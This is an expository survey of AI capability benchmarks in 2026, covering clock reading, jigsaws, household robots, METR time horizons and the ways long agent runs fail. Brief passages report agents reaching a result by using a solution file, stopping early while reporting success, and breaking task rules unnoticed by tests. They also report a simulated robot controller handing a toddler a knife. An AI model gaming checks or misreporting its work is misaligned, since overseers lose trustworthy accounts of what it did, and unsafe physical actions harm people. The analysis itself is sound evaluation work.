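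A later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, ranked Alibaba's Qwen3-VL Instruct first in reading analogue clocks, with 39.4%. Stanford HAI reported a score of 50.1% in April 2026, which *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) attributes to GPT-5.4. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people. The gap between models and people shrank from 76 points to 24 in a year.

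Extra reasoning does not seem to have been the cause, at least at first. On the leaderboard that Qwen3-VL Instruct led, the "Thinking" version of the same model scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. ClockBench suggests that the task requires reasoning about the image itself, and long chains of words are not much use for that.

Lack of training data is a more promising explanation. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* mentions two hypotheses, that training sets contain too few pictures of clocks and that the position of the hands is hard to describe in words. The existing pictures also show 10:10 disproportionately often, because advertisers set watches to that time, which buyers find attractive.

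Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, measured the effect on 52 image generators. When the request gave no time, all three clocks were at 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models got all three right in 34% of pictures when the request gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described the position of the hands in words. Adding a drawing of the correct dial raised the success rate to 75%. The experiment bears on ClockBench only indirectly, because drawing a clock is a different task from reading one and image generators are not language models. Still, it shows that a skewed set of examples can produce a specific, persistent error, and that adding a picture can correct it more often than words alone.

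Illingworth thinks progress was quick because anyone can generate as many labelled clock faces as they like, once a benchmark makes it worth doing. If so, training effort explains the old gap better than evolution does, since the models improved without having a body or evolving.

### Jigsaw puzzles

Jigsaw puzzles are unusually good at distinguishing a model's ability to plan from its ability to see. In *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles* (2026), the screenwriter John August describes spending several days in July 2026 trying to get OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and several Claude models to solve some. He began with photographs of loose pieces, all the right way up, and asked for five pairs that fit together. Codex wrote a sensible plan, but none of the five pairs it proposed came close to fitting.

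Claude Fable then suggested a better method. It would trace each piece's edge as a curve, place one corner at (0, 0) and the next at (*L*, 0), and record about 100 evenly spaced points along the curve. Two pieces that fit share the same cut, so one curve should match the other when reversed and flipped. The average distance between their points measures how well the pieces fit.

The geometry is correct, but it depends on finding the corners. On a 100-piece Snoopy puzzle, Claude Opus 4.8 often located the corners incorrectly, and it never finished even the border. The models handled the mathematics easily but had trouble detecting the edges of the pieces, much as Moravec would have predicted. They did better without photographs. Codex solved a 36-piece digital puzzle on the first attempt, though it struggled with a simple bullseye pattern. It completed another puzzle by using a solution it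 found in the folder.

August's trials were informal, and he invited readers to show what he had done wrong. He also cites a 2025 benchmark built from 1,100 photographs, on which the best models put the pieces back in order about 30% of the time and people did so more than 90% of the time. The two tests are too different to show a trend, and neither covers GPT-6 Astra or later models.

The most informative result August cites is from a study that trained models on jigsaws by reinforcement learning. The models started out close to random guessing on the simplest puzzles. After training, they were almost perfect on these, could handle more complex arrangements they had not seen, and in some set-ups improved at other visual tasks too. They improved through practice, without a body or a new vision system, so this study supports the data explanation more directly than anything from ClockBench.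 But its puzzles were much tidier than August's photographs.

### Robots in the home

People most often invoke Moravec's paradox when discussing household work, and forecasts about household robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020.

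Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a direct test from November 2026. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, on ten household and industrial tasks. The model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A separate program kept the robot balanced, so the models did not need that evolved skill.

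In Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra came first of nine models with 71.0 points out of 100, including partial credit, and fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for finding their way through a warehouse, and Astra also earned full marks for playing a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in total. Their main weakness was grasping. Every time a model put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

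Another test, Robots' Last Exam, indicates how much of the difficulty comes from having a body. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc* reports that nine models attempted 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and offices. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. When the models had to control a simulated two-armed robot with limited reach, none of them finished a job. The length of the jobs probably contributed too, since Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 short, separate tasks.

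Seeing and acting are hard to separate in these tasks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first in writing and then as the controller of a simulated robot. In writing, the models almost always behaved well. With the robot, they had to work out the scene for themselves and often misunderstood it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 robot runs, though it responded appropriately when the scene was described in words. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this is not the rate one would see in a real home.

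The gap is closing quickly. In the test by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and its successor 71.0, while Claude Fable rose from 29.1 in version 5.1 to 57.5 in version 5.2. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks. On five of these, tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Most tasks with real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow, partly because of the harness. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright with a pair of robot arms. New control software raised its successes from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10 and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model.

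The two best systems in Playground's index are language models, ahead of every system designed to control robots. These models learned mostly from text and pictures and needed only a little practice to learn much of the rest, which suggests that a machine doesn't have to grow up in a body to learn manual skills. They haven't mastered grasping, which in people relies on touch, and text and pictures contain almost nothing about how much pressure to apply. Hardware is a less likely obstacle in general, because the best robot hands now match human ones for dexterity, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

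The same article points out that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. The best evidence of endurance comes from a robot built only to fold towels. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports that the machine, from the French start-up Gobano Robotics, worked in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a success rate of 99.5%, at 68% of a human worker's pace. Folding cloth is a classic example of a task that is easy for people and hard for robots.

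### Cognitive dark matter

Seeing and moving do at least leave records, such as photographs and video. Some mental functions leave hardly any. Mineault and colleagues, who first set out their account in March 2026 and revised it in August, call these cognitive dark matter, after the matter that astronomers can't see but infer from its gravity. They mean brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to work out from behaviour alone. Their list includes:

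- metacognition, or keeping track of one's own thinking;
- cognitive flexibility, such as dropping a strategy that isn't working;
- lifelong learning;
- abductive reasoning, the leap from some observations to a new explanation;
- social and common-sense reasoning;
- emotional intelligence.

One argument is that training data consist mostly of the finished results of people's work. An essay doesn't contain the paragraphs the writer considered and rejected, and few people write down the moment they realise a plan is failing. A model trained to reproduce the results can therefore get familiar cases right without learning the process behind them, and it will then fail where that process is needed.

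The researchers asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, to write a web page for practising three chess positions in which White can checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but none was reliable, most often because the positions were invalid. In one position, Black was already in check although it was White's turn. The program had loaded a chess library that could have caught this error. The researchers then gave Claude's coding agent repeated feedback, but it kept using the same failing approach. They write that a novice programmer might have had trouble with the movable pieces but would at least have checked that the page worked as intended.

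Like Moravec's argument, this account concerns what the mind does unnoticed, but it does not depend on how old a skill is. Visual perception is ancient, and the table that Mineault and colleagues use lists it as mastered, along with face recognition. Abductive reasoning is presumably much younger and is on the list of missing functions. The account depends instead on whether a skill leaves usable traces, which makes it a version of the data explanation, extended well beyond the senses. It also resembles the idea of tacit knowledge, although it concerns how people think rather than what they know.

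The evidence for it is suggestive at best. Mineault and colleagues classified the 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to launch three models in late 2025. Almost all tested functions such as planning and logical reasoning, on which AI had made partial progress, and very few tested the functions AI lacks. But the table ranks functions partly by how much AI research has explored them, so the lowest-ranked would be expected to appear rarely in benchmarks. Mineault and colleagues also found that the largest brain-imaging datasets concentrate on vision and language, where AI is strong. The datasets can't have caused that strength, because developers didn't train their models on brain scans. Vision and language are probably easy both to record and to study. ActiveVision also casts doubt on whether models have mastered visual perception, though the table puts visual attention and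 eye movements one tier below it.

Mineault and colleagues propose three kinds of data to fill the gap. First, researchers could run very large behavioural experiments, fit mathematical models of how people decide, and train AI on the hidden quantities those models infer. Second, they could record people during a task, by tracking their eyes or mouse movements or asking them to think aloud. Eye tracking would suit the tasks in ActiveVision, where the answer "ten" doesn't show how a person scanned the picture to reach it. Third, they could record brain activity and behaviour together. Several teams have already fine-tuned audio and video models on brain recordings and seen improvements on tasks involving meaning and social understanding.

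The suggested first milestone is about 500 hours of well-labelled recordings. The figure is based on the size of datasets that neuroscientists have widely reused, and nobody knows how much a language model would need. Models may also acquire the missing functions without such data, and Mineault and colleagues accept that ordinary AI research may provide them first. They cite models' trouble with unfamiliar rules as a sign of low flexibility, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness, according to ARC Prize. A fair test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the recordings and one with the same amount of ordinary data, and see which one stops to check its chess positions.

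## How success falls as tasks get longer

Some failures may be due more to a task's length than to any particular skill the model lacks. An eight-hour programming job has many more steps than an eight-minute one, and if a single wrong step can ruin the result, a model that is good at every step will still often fail at the whole job. Models do fail more often at longer tasks, but these also tend to be harder in other ways, so isolating the effect of length takes some work. Most of the evidence comes from the evaluator METR.

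### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may spend well under an hour on a two-hour task.

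*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. Its 170 tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data between two formats, with only example files to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take 30 hours.

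The estimate has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt has less influence. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.
2. The model attempts the same tasks as an agent. METR ran each task about eight times in 2025 and now runs it six times. An automatic check decides whether each attempt succeeded.
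3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the length of a task, the predicted success rate is *p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). The fitting procedure chooses *h* and *β* separately for each model.
4. METR reads the horizons off the curve. Success is 50% when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. It is 80% when (*t*/*h*)^*β* = 1/4, which gives an 80% horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/*β*).

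The number *β* measures how steeply success falls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its *β* was about 1. A lower *β* means a flatter curve and a wider gap between the two horizons.

### Results up to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues also tested older models and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table shows METR's estimates for some well-known models.

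| Model | Year of release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | about 16 hours |

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if they doubled every seven months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also added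 hard-to-score tasks, and that models were weaker on them.

The horizon estimate for any single model is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The older task set contains few tasks that the best models can't do, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours on it are unreliable. New tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing people on 50 very long ones would cost more than a million dollars.

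The rate of growth is more certain than the individual horizons, because a set of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together. But the estimated rate still depends on the set. When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

The November figure of 27 hours is hard to compare with the 16 hours for Mythos Preview because the tasks are different. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) warned in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty might not rise with length among new, longer tasks as it did among the old ones. If it rises more slowly, horizons will grow quickly without much improvement in the models.

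Even so, the figure is close to what one forecaster expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. When METR put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours only weeks later, the forecaster decided that the forecast had been too low.

### Criticism of the measure

METR's graph of horizons against release dates is one of the most widely shared charts in AI and has drawn much criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to both the tasks and the people. Witkin argues that the tasks are unlike real work because an automatic check scores them all, nobody has to coordinate or compete with others, resources are rarely limited and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR's own paper lists these differences.

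Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource, to test whether messiness affects performance. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy ones, so progress in this set wasn't confined to the tidiest tasks. Real jobs can be much messier than anything in the set, so the time horizons may not apply to them.

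Witkin also calls the human sample extremely small and biased. It is certainly small, with typically about four attempts per task by Nguyen and Fithian's count. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on experts' figures. The sample is also unrepresentative of people who know the work. When METR gave contractors some repairs to its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. METR accepts this and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. If the same ratio held for the newest tasks, a 27-hour task would take someone familiar with the project between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

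Kwa and colleagues reply that the trend would matter even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, because horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year. This argument holds if the horizons are off by the same factor at every task length, but newcomers may lose proportionally more time on large projects than on small ones. In that case, METR overstates the length of the longest tasks most, and horizons are growing more slowly than they appear to be.

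In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded in May 2026 to the alarm over Mythos Preview's result. He pointed out that the graph covers only software, and that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters. METR agrees that horizons vary greatly between fields, probably by several orders of magnitude, though it found similar exponential growth in other fields. The point about tools matters less for judging what AI can do, because METR measures a model together with its harness, which is also how most people use it.

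Marcus's main objection is that a 50% success rate is a low standard. METR uses 50% because it is the easiest rate to estimate. In the original study, the 80% horizon grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. METR has no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Anyone who has to rely on a model still needs to know how much shorter a task must be for the model to complete it reliably. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, but puts the equivalent for real work inside OpenAI and Google at minutes.

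### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposes a simple rule relating task length to reliability, which assumes that the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of task length that an attempt fails, given that it has not failed so far. Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard rate, because an atom that has survived for a year is as likely to decay in the next minute as it was at the start.

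If the hazard rate is *λ*, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is *S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*). This must equal one half at the 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, so *λ* = ln 2 / *T*₅₀ and

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

The 50% horizon is therefore the model's half-life. Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *t* = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 × *T*₅₀. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of *T*₅₀ and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

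The same curve results if a task is a chain of equal steps that must all succeed, each with the same independent chance of success. Doubling the number of steps squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why a model that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one by treating it as two eight-hour tasks. It also suggests that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

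Ord's rule fitted the models of early 2025 fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 of its 50% horizon, which is close to the 0.32 the rule predicts, given the noise in the data. The rule fits Claude Opus 4.6 much less well. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's estimate is about 70 minutes. This gap is not decisive by itself, because if the true 50% horizon were 5 hours, at the bottom of the interval, the rule would predict 97 minutes.

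The evidence across many models is stronger. Gus Hamilton fitted them with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines fail:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

The hazard rate is constant if the shape parameter *k* is 1, rises as a task goes on if *k* is greater than 1, and falls if *k* is less than 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and had changed little over the years. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

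For Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.49, so the hazard rate at four hours is about half the rate at one hour. The close fit to this one model is no evidence for the Weibull curve, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two points. The useful finding is that *k* is well below 1.

Success on real work also falls more slowly than it would with a constant hazard rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight. With a constant hazard rate, the second figure would be about 21%.

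People's success falls even more slowly. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would reduce this to 25% at three hours, 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve, but people succeeded at more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks. Ord's 2025 essay understates this gap because it gives the constant-rate prediction at twelve hours as 6.25%, halving the success rate at the last two doublings instead of squaring it. Hamilton's value of *k* for people is 0.37.

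The 80% horizon is about 0.3 of the 50% horizon for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, 0.2 for the leading models from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, and 0.04 for people. Mineault and colleagues think the difference reflects metacognition, because people notice when something has gone wrong, and they learn and have new ideas as they work. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the extra training developers introduced with GPT-4 gave models some of this ability to recover from mistakes. Between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold while the ratio stayed much the same. On their account, models over that period came to make fewer mistakes per step but got no better at recovering from them.

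### Why a falling hazard rate may be an illusion

We can't tell directly from METR's data whether agents become less likely to fail as they work, because the data record whether each attempt succeeded but not when it went wrong. Estimates of the hazard rate, the chance that an agent that hasn't yet failed will fail in the next moment, come from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones. The rate can therefore appear to fall even if it is constant within every task.

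Suppose that 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible for a model, perhaps because they require a tool it can't use. On the others it has a constant hazard rate and a half-life of 40 hours. Its overall success rate is

*S*(*t*) = 0.85 × 2^(−*t*/40)

The 50% horizon is 40 × log₂(0.85/0.5), or 30.6 hours. The 80% horizon is 40 × log₂(0.85/0.8), or 3.5 hours, which is only 0.11 of the 50% horizon even though no task has a falling hazard rate. The gap is this large because the impossible tasks account for most of the failures that an 80% success rate allows. The model has to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, and it does so only when they are short. It needs to complete 59% of them to reach 50% overall.

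A similar mixture reproduces the figures for Opus 4.6. If 16% of tasks are impossible and the half-life on the rest is 16 hours, the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is 68 minutes. Ord mentioned in a footnote to the 2025 essay that combining tasks with different hazard rates would have this effect. He made the same point about METR's human curve, which combines people of different ability.

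The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a great deal elsewhere. All four curves in the table have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and the last three also match or nearly match Opus 4.6's 80% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 48-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 6% |
| METR's logistic curve | 70 minutes | 19 seconds | 30% |
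| Weibull, *k* = 0.49 | 70 minutes | 7 seconds | 26% |
| Mixture, 16% impossible | 68 minutes | none | 10% |

The mixture has no 99% horizon because shortening a task doesn't help if the model can't do it at all. This is too pessimistic for very short tasks, few of which are impossible for a current model. But the estimates of the 99% horizon vary so widely that there is good reason to distrust any claim about 99% reliability that rests on METR's data. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull overall, and that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain.

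### What happens when a model tries again

Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether a model fails because of random slips or because it can't do the task. In its FAQ on time horizons, METR reports results for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only 3% of the time.

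Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in METR's data on 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result. The expected figure would be about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task. So tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for models, and the difference persists from one attempt to the next.

This supports the idea of a mixture, but not the simplest version, in which some tasks are impossible and the rest are equally difficult. That version explains why GPT-5 always failed at some tasks, but not why it always succeeded at so many others. In the example where 15% of tasks are impossible, a model at its 50% horizon has a 59% chance of success on each possible task, so it would succeed six times in a row only 4% of the time. The chance of success on real tasks must range from nearly 100% to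 nearly zero, with many tasks in between.

### How much of the failure is due to length

If GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, then about a sixth of all attempts were failures on those tasks, and a third were failures on tasks it never completed. By this rough estimate, about two-thirds of its failures came from tasks it never completed.

The model may have been able to solve some of those tasks. If it has a 10% chance of success on a task, it has a 53% chance of failing all six attempts. But tasks in this group differ in length by at most a factor of two. With a constant hazard rate, GPT-5's success rate would be 63% on the shortest and 40% on the longest, so length alone can't account for a rate as low as 10%. On a task with such a low rate, the model must be much more likely to fail per minute than on others of the same length.

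Nguyen and Fithian's other main finding also counts against length as the direct cause. They estimated each task's difficulty for models from the pattern of successes and failures, then compared it with the time people took. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of length for most of the range, but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For a model with a 15-minute half-life, Ord's rule would predict that the success rate falls from 91% on 2-minute tasks to 25% on 30-minute tasks. The finding also means that equal steps on METR's graph are not equal improvements, because going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

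Length can also matter indirectly, because a longer task is more likely to include something the model can't do. If each hour of work has a 5.6% chance of containing such an obstacle, half of all 12-hour tasks will contain at least one. Success then falls with length exactly as Ord's rule predicts, with a half-life of 12 hours, but retrying a failed task doesn't help. An exponential curve could therefore come from gaps in particular abilities just as well as from accumulated slips.

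METR's tasks can't isolate the effect of length, because the longer ones also demand different kinds of work. Tasks under a minute mainly test knowledge, while an eight-hour task may require designing and testing a substantial program. METR also excludes work that is long only because it is repetitive. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. But if a customer needs all thousand answers to be right, a model that is 99.9% reliable on each problem has only a 37% chance of succeeding.

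For the kind of work METR tests, accumulated slips probably explain a minority of the failures near a model's horizon. Most happen because the task is hard for the model in some more specific way, and length is a useful but imperfect sign of that difficulty. Breaking a long job into shorter pieces should therefore help less than Ord's original rule suggests, because one of the pieces will often contain the part the model can't do.

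## What goes wrong during long work

An agent that works for hours can fail even though it could do each part separately. An early error may become the basis for later work, or the model's own mistakes may make further mistakes more likely. The harness may drop details when it shortens a long history. The agent may keep to a plan after the situation has changed, or stop early and report success. These problems are all easy to find in the logs of failed runs, but a log rarely shows whether length caused the failure, because the agent may have met a step that was too hard. The most useful experiments therefore keep the steps the same and change something else.

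### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on a long task made entirely of easy steps. Each model had a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

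If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p* and never corrects itself, its success rate falls to *s* after

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. With *p* = 0.99, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. With *p* = 0.999 it is 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the horizon ten times longer. A horizon of 15 steps implies an accuracy of about 95% per step, which is clearly worse than these models managed on the first turn. Their accuracy was falling as they went.

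To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the text did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The steps were equally easy in every version, so the errors must have caused the extra decline. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from pretraining, because a text full of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum. Very large models handled 100 turns of correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

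Reasoning kept earlier mistakes from lowering accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one, possibly because their reasoning never referred back to earlier answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. By September 2025, the problem was therefore already solvable for simple, repetitive steps.

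### Building on an early error

An agent repairing a program can't ignore its earlier steps, because later ones depend on them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biology, using labels that people had checked. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, these figures rose to 40.4% and 58.1%.

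Errors would also cluster if some stretches of a task were harder than others, so the clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next. The researchers had language models sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, which suggests that earlier errors do lead to later ones. But about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point.

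*Capable but Unreliable* (Wilson Lee, 2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. The successful runs shared a core set of tool calls. Failed runs kept to this core about as closely as successful ones for the first half, then drifted. Each call outside the core made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. At the midpoint, a monitor restarted the third of runs furthest from the core, which raised their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. The model and the task were unchanged, so the gain came from abandoning runs that had gone wrong. The gain was modest, which fits the evidence from METR's tasks that most failures recur when a model tries again.

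### Details lost in a summary

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When a run approaches the limit, the harness usually asks the model to summarise its work, deletes the history and has it continue from the summary. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that, in more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, memory and planning failures became dominant as tasks grew longer. However, a language model assigned those causes by reading the logs. An experiment that changes only the memory is better evidence.

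Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, kept the harness the same and varied how much text could build up before a summary, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run at the lowest setting and at most about two at the highest. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers but stayed level on a test of rebuilding programs from scratch. The samples were small, with three papers, two programs and two runs of each.

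Frequent summaries did little harm because the agents could reread their work on disk, but the summaries did lose rules. The prompt for rebuilding a program banned copying the original, using the internet and submitting anything that wasn't an original implementation. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A test of the finished program may never show that a rule was lost, because an agent can get full marks while breaking it.

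A summary can also preserve an error. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that the agent has no other record of the deleted history in its context, so it later treats anything false in the summary as established. But poor memory can't explain every collapse. In a simulated vending business described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), every model had some runs that ended in loops it couldn't escape, with no clear link to the size of its context window.

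### Keeping to a plan that no longer works

Some agents have the information they need and don't act on it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable repair tasks and added obstacles that only outside help could remove. They marked the step at which each agent had seen enough evidence to know it needed help. Across eight models and 19,371 runs, nearly every agent that needed help reached that step, but about a third kept trying until their budget ran out. Giving agents a tool for requesting help cut that share from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool didn't make the diagnosis any easier, so most of these agents could apparently recognise that they were stuck but needed an obvious alternative to carrying on.

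In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), some commands stop working after the rules change. Qwen 3.6 27B used outdated commands 3.67 times per task, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 2.33 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. An agent may need one failed call to discover a change, so Gemini's figure is close to the best we could expect. Adding a persistent memory cut Gemini's figure by more than half but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, possibly because its notes still contained the old commands.

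Agents can also miss a change altogether. In 36.3% of eligible episodes in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents described their environment identically before and after it changed. This is weaker evidence of stubbornness, because an agent that never discovered a factor is unlikely to notice when it changes.

### A season of betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptation over a much longer period. Agents managed a betting bankroll through the 2023–24 season of English football's Premier League, one matchday at a time. They used match records going back to 1993, player statistics and bookmakers' odds to build programs that predicted results. After each matchday they received the latest results and could revise their approach. A season took 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

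The name comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. If a winning bet earns a profit of *r* times the stake, and its chance of winning is *p*, the rule is to stake this fraction of the bankroll:

*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

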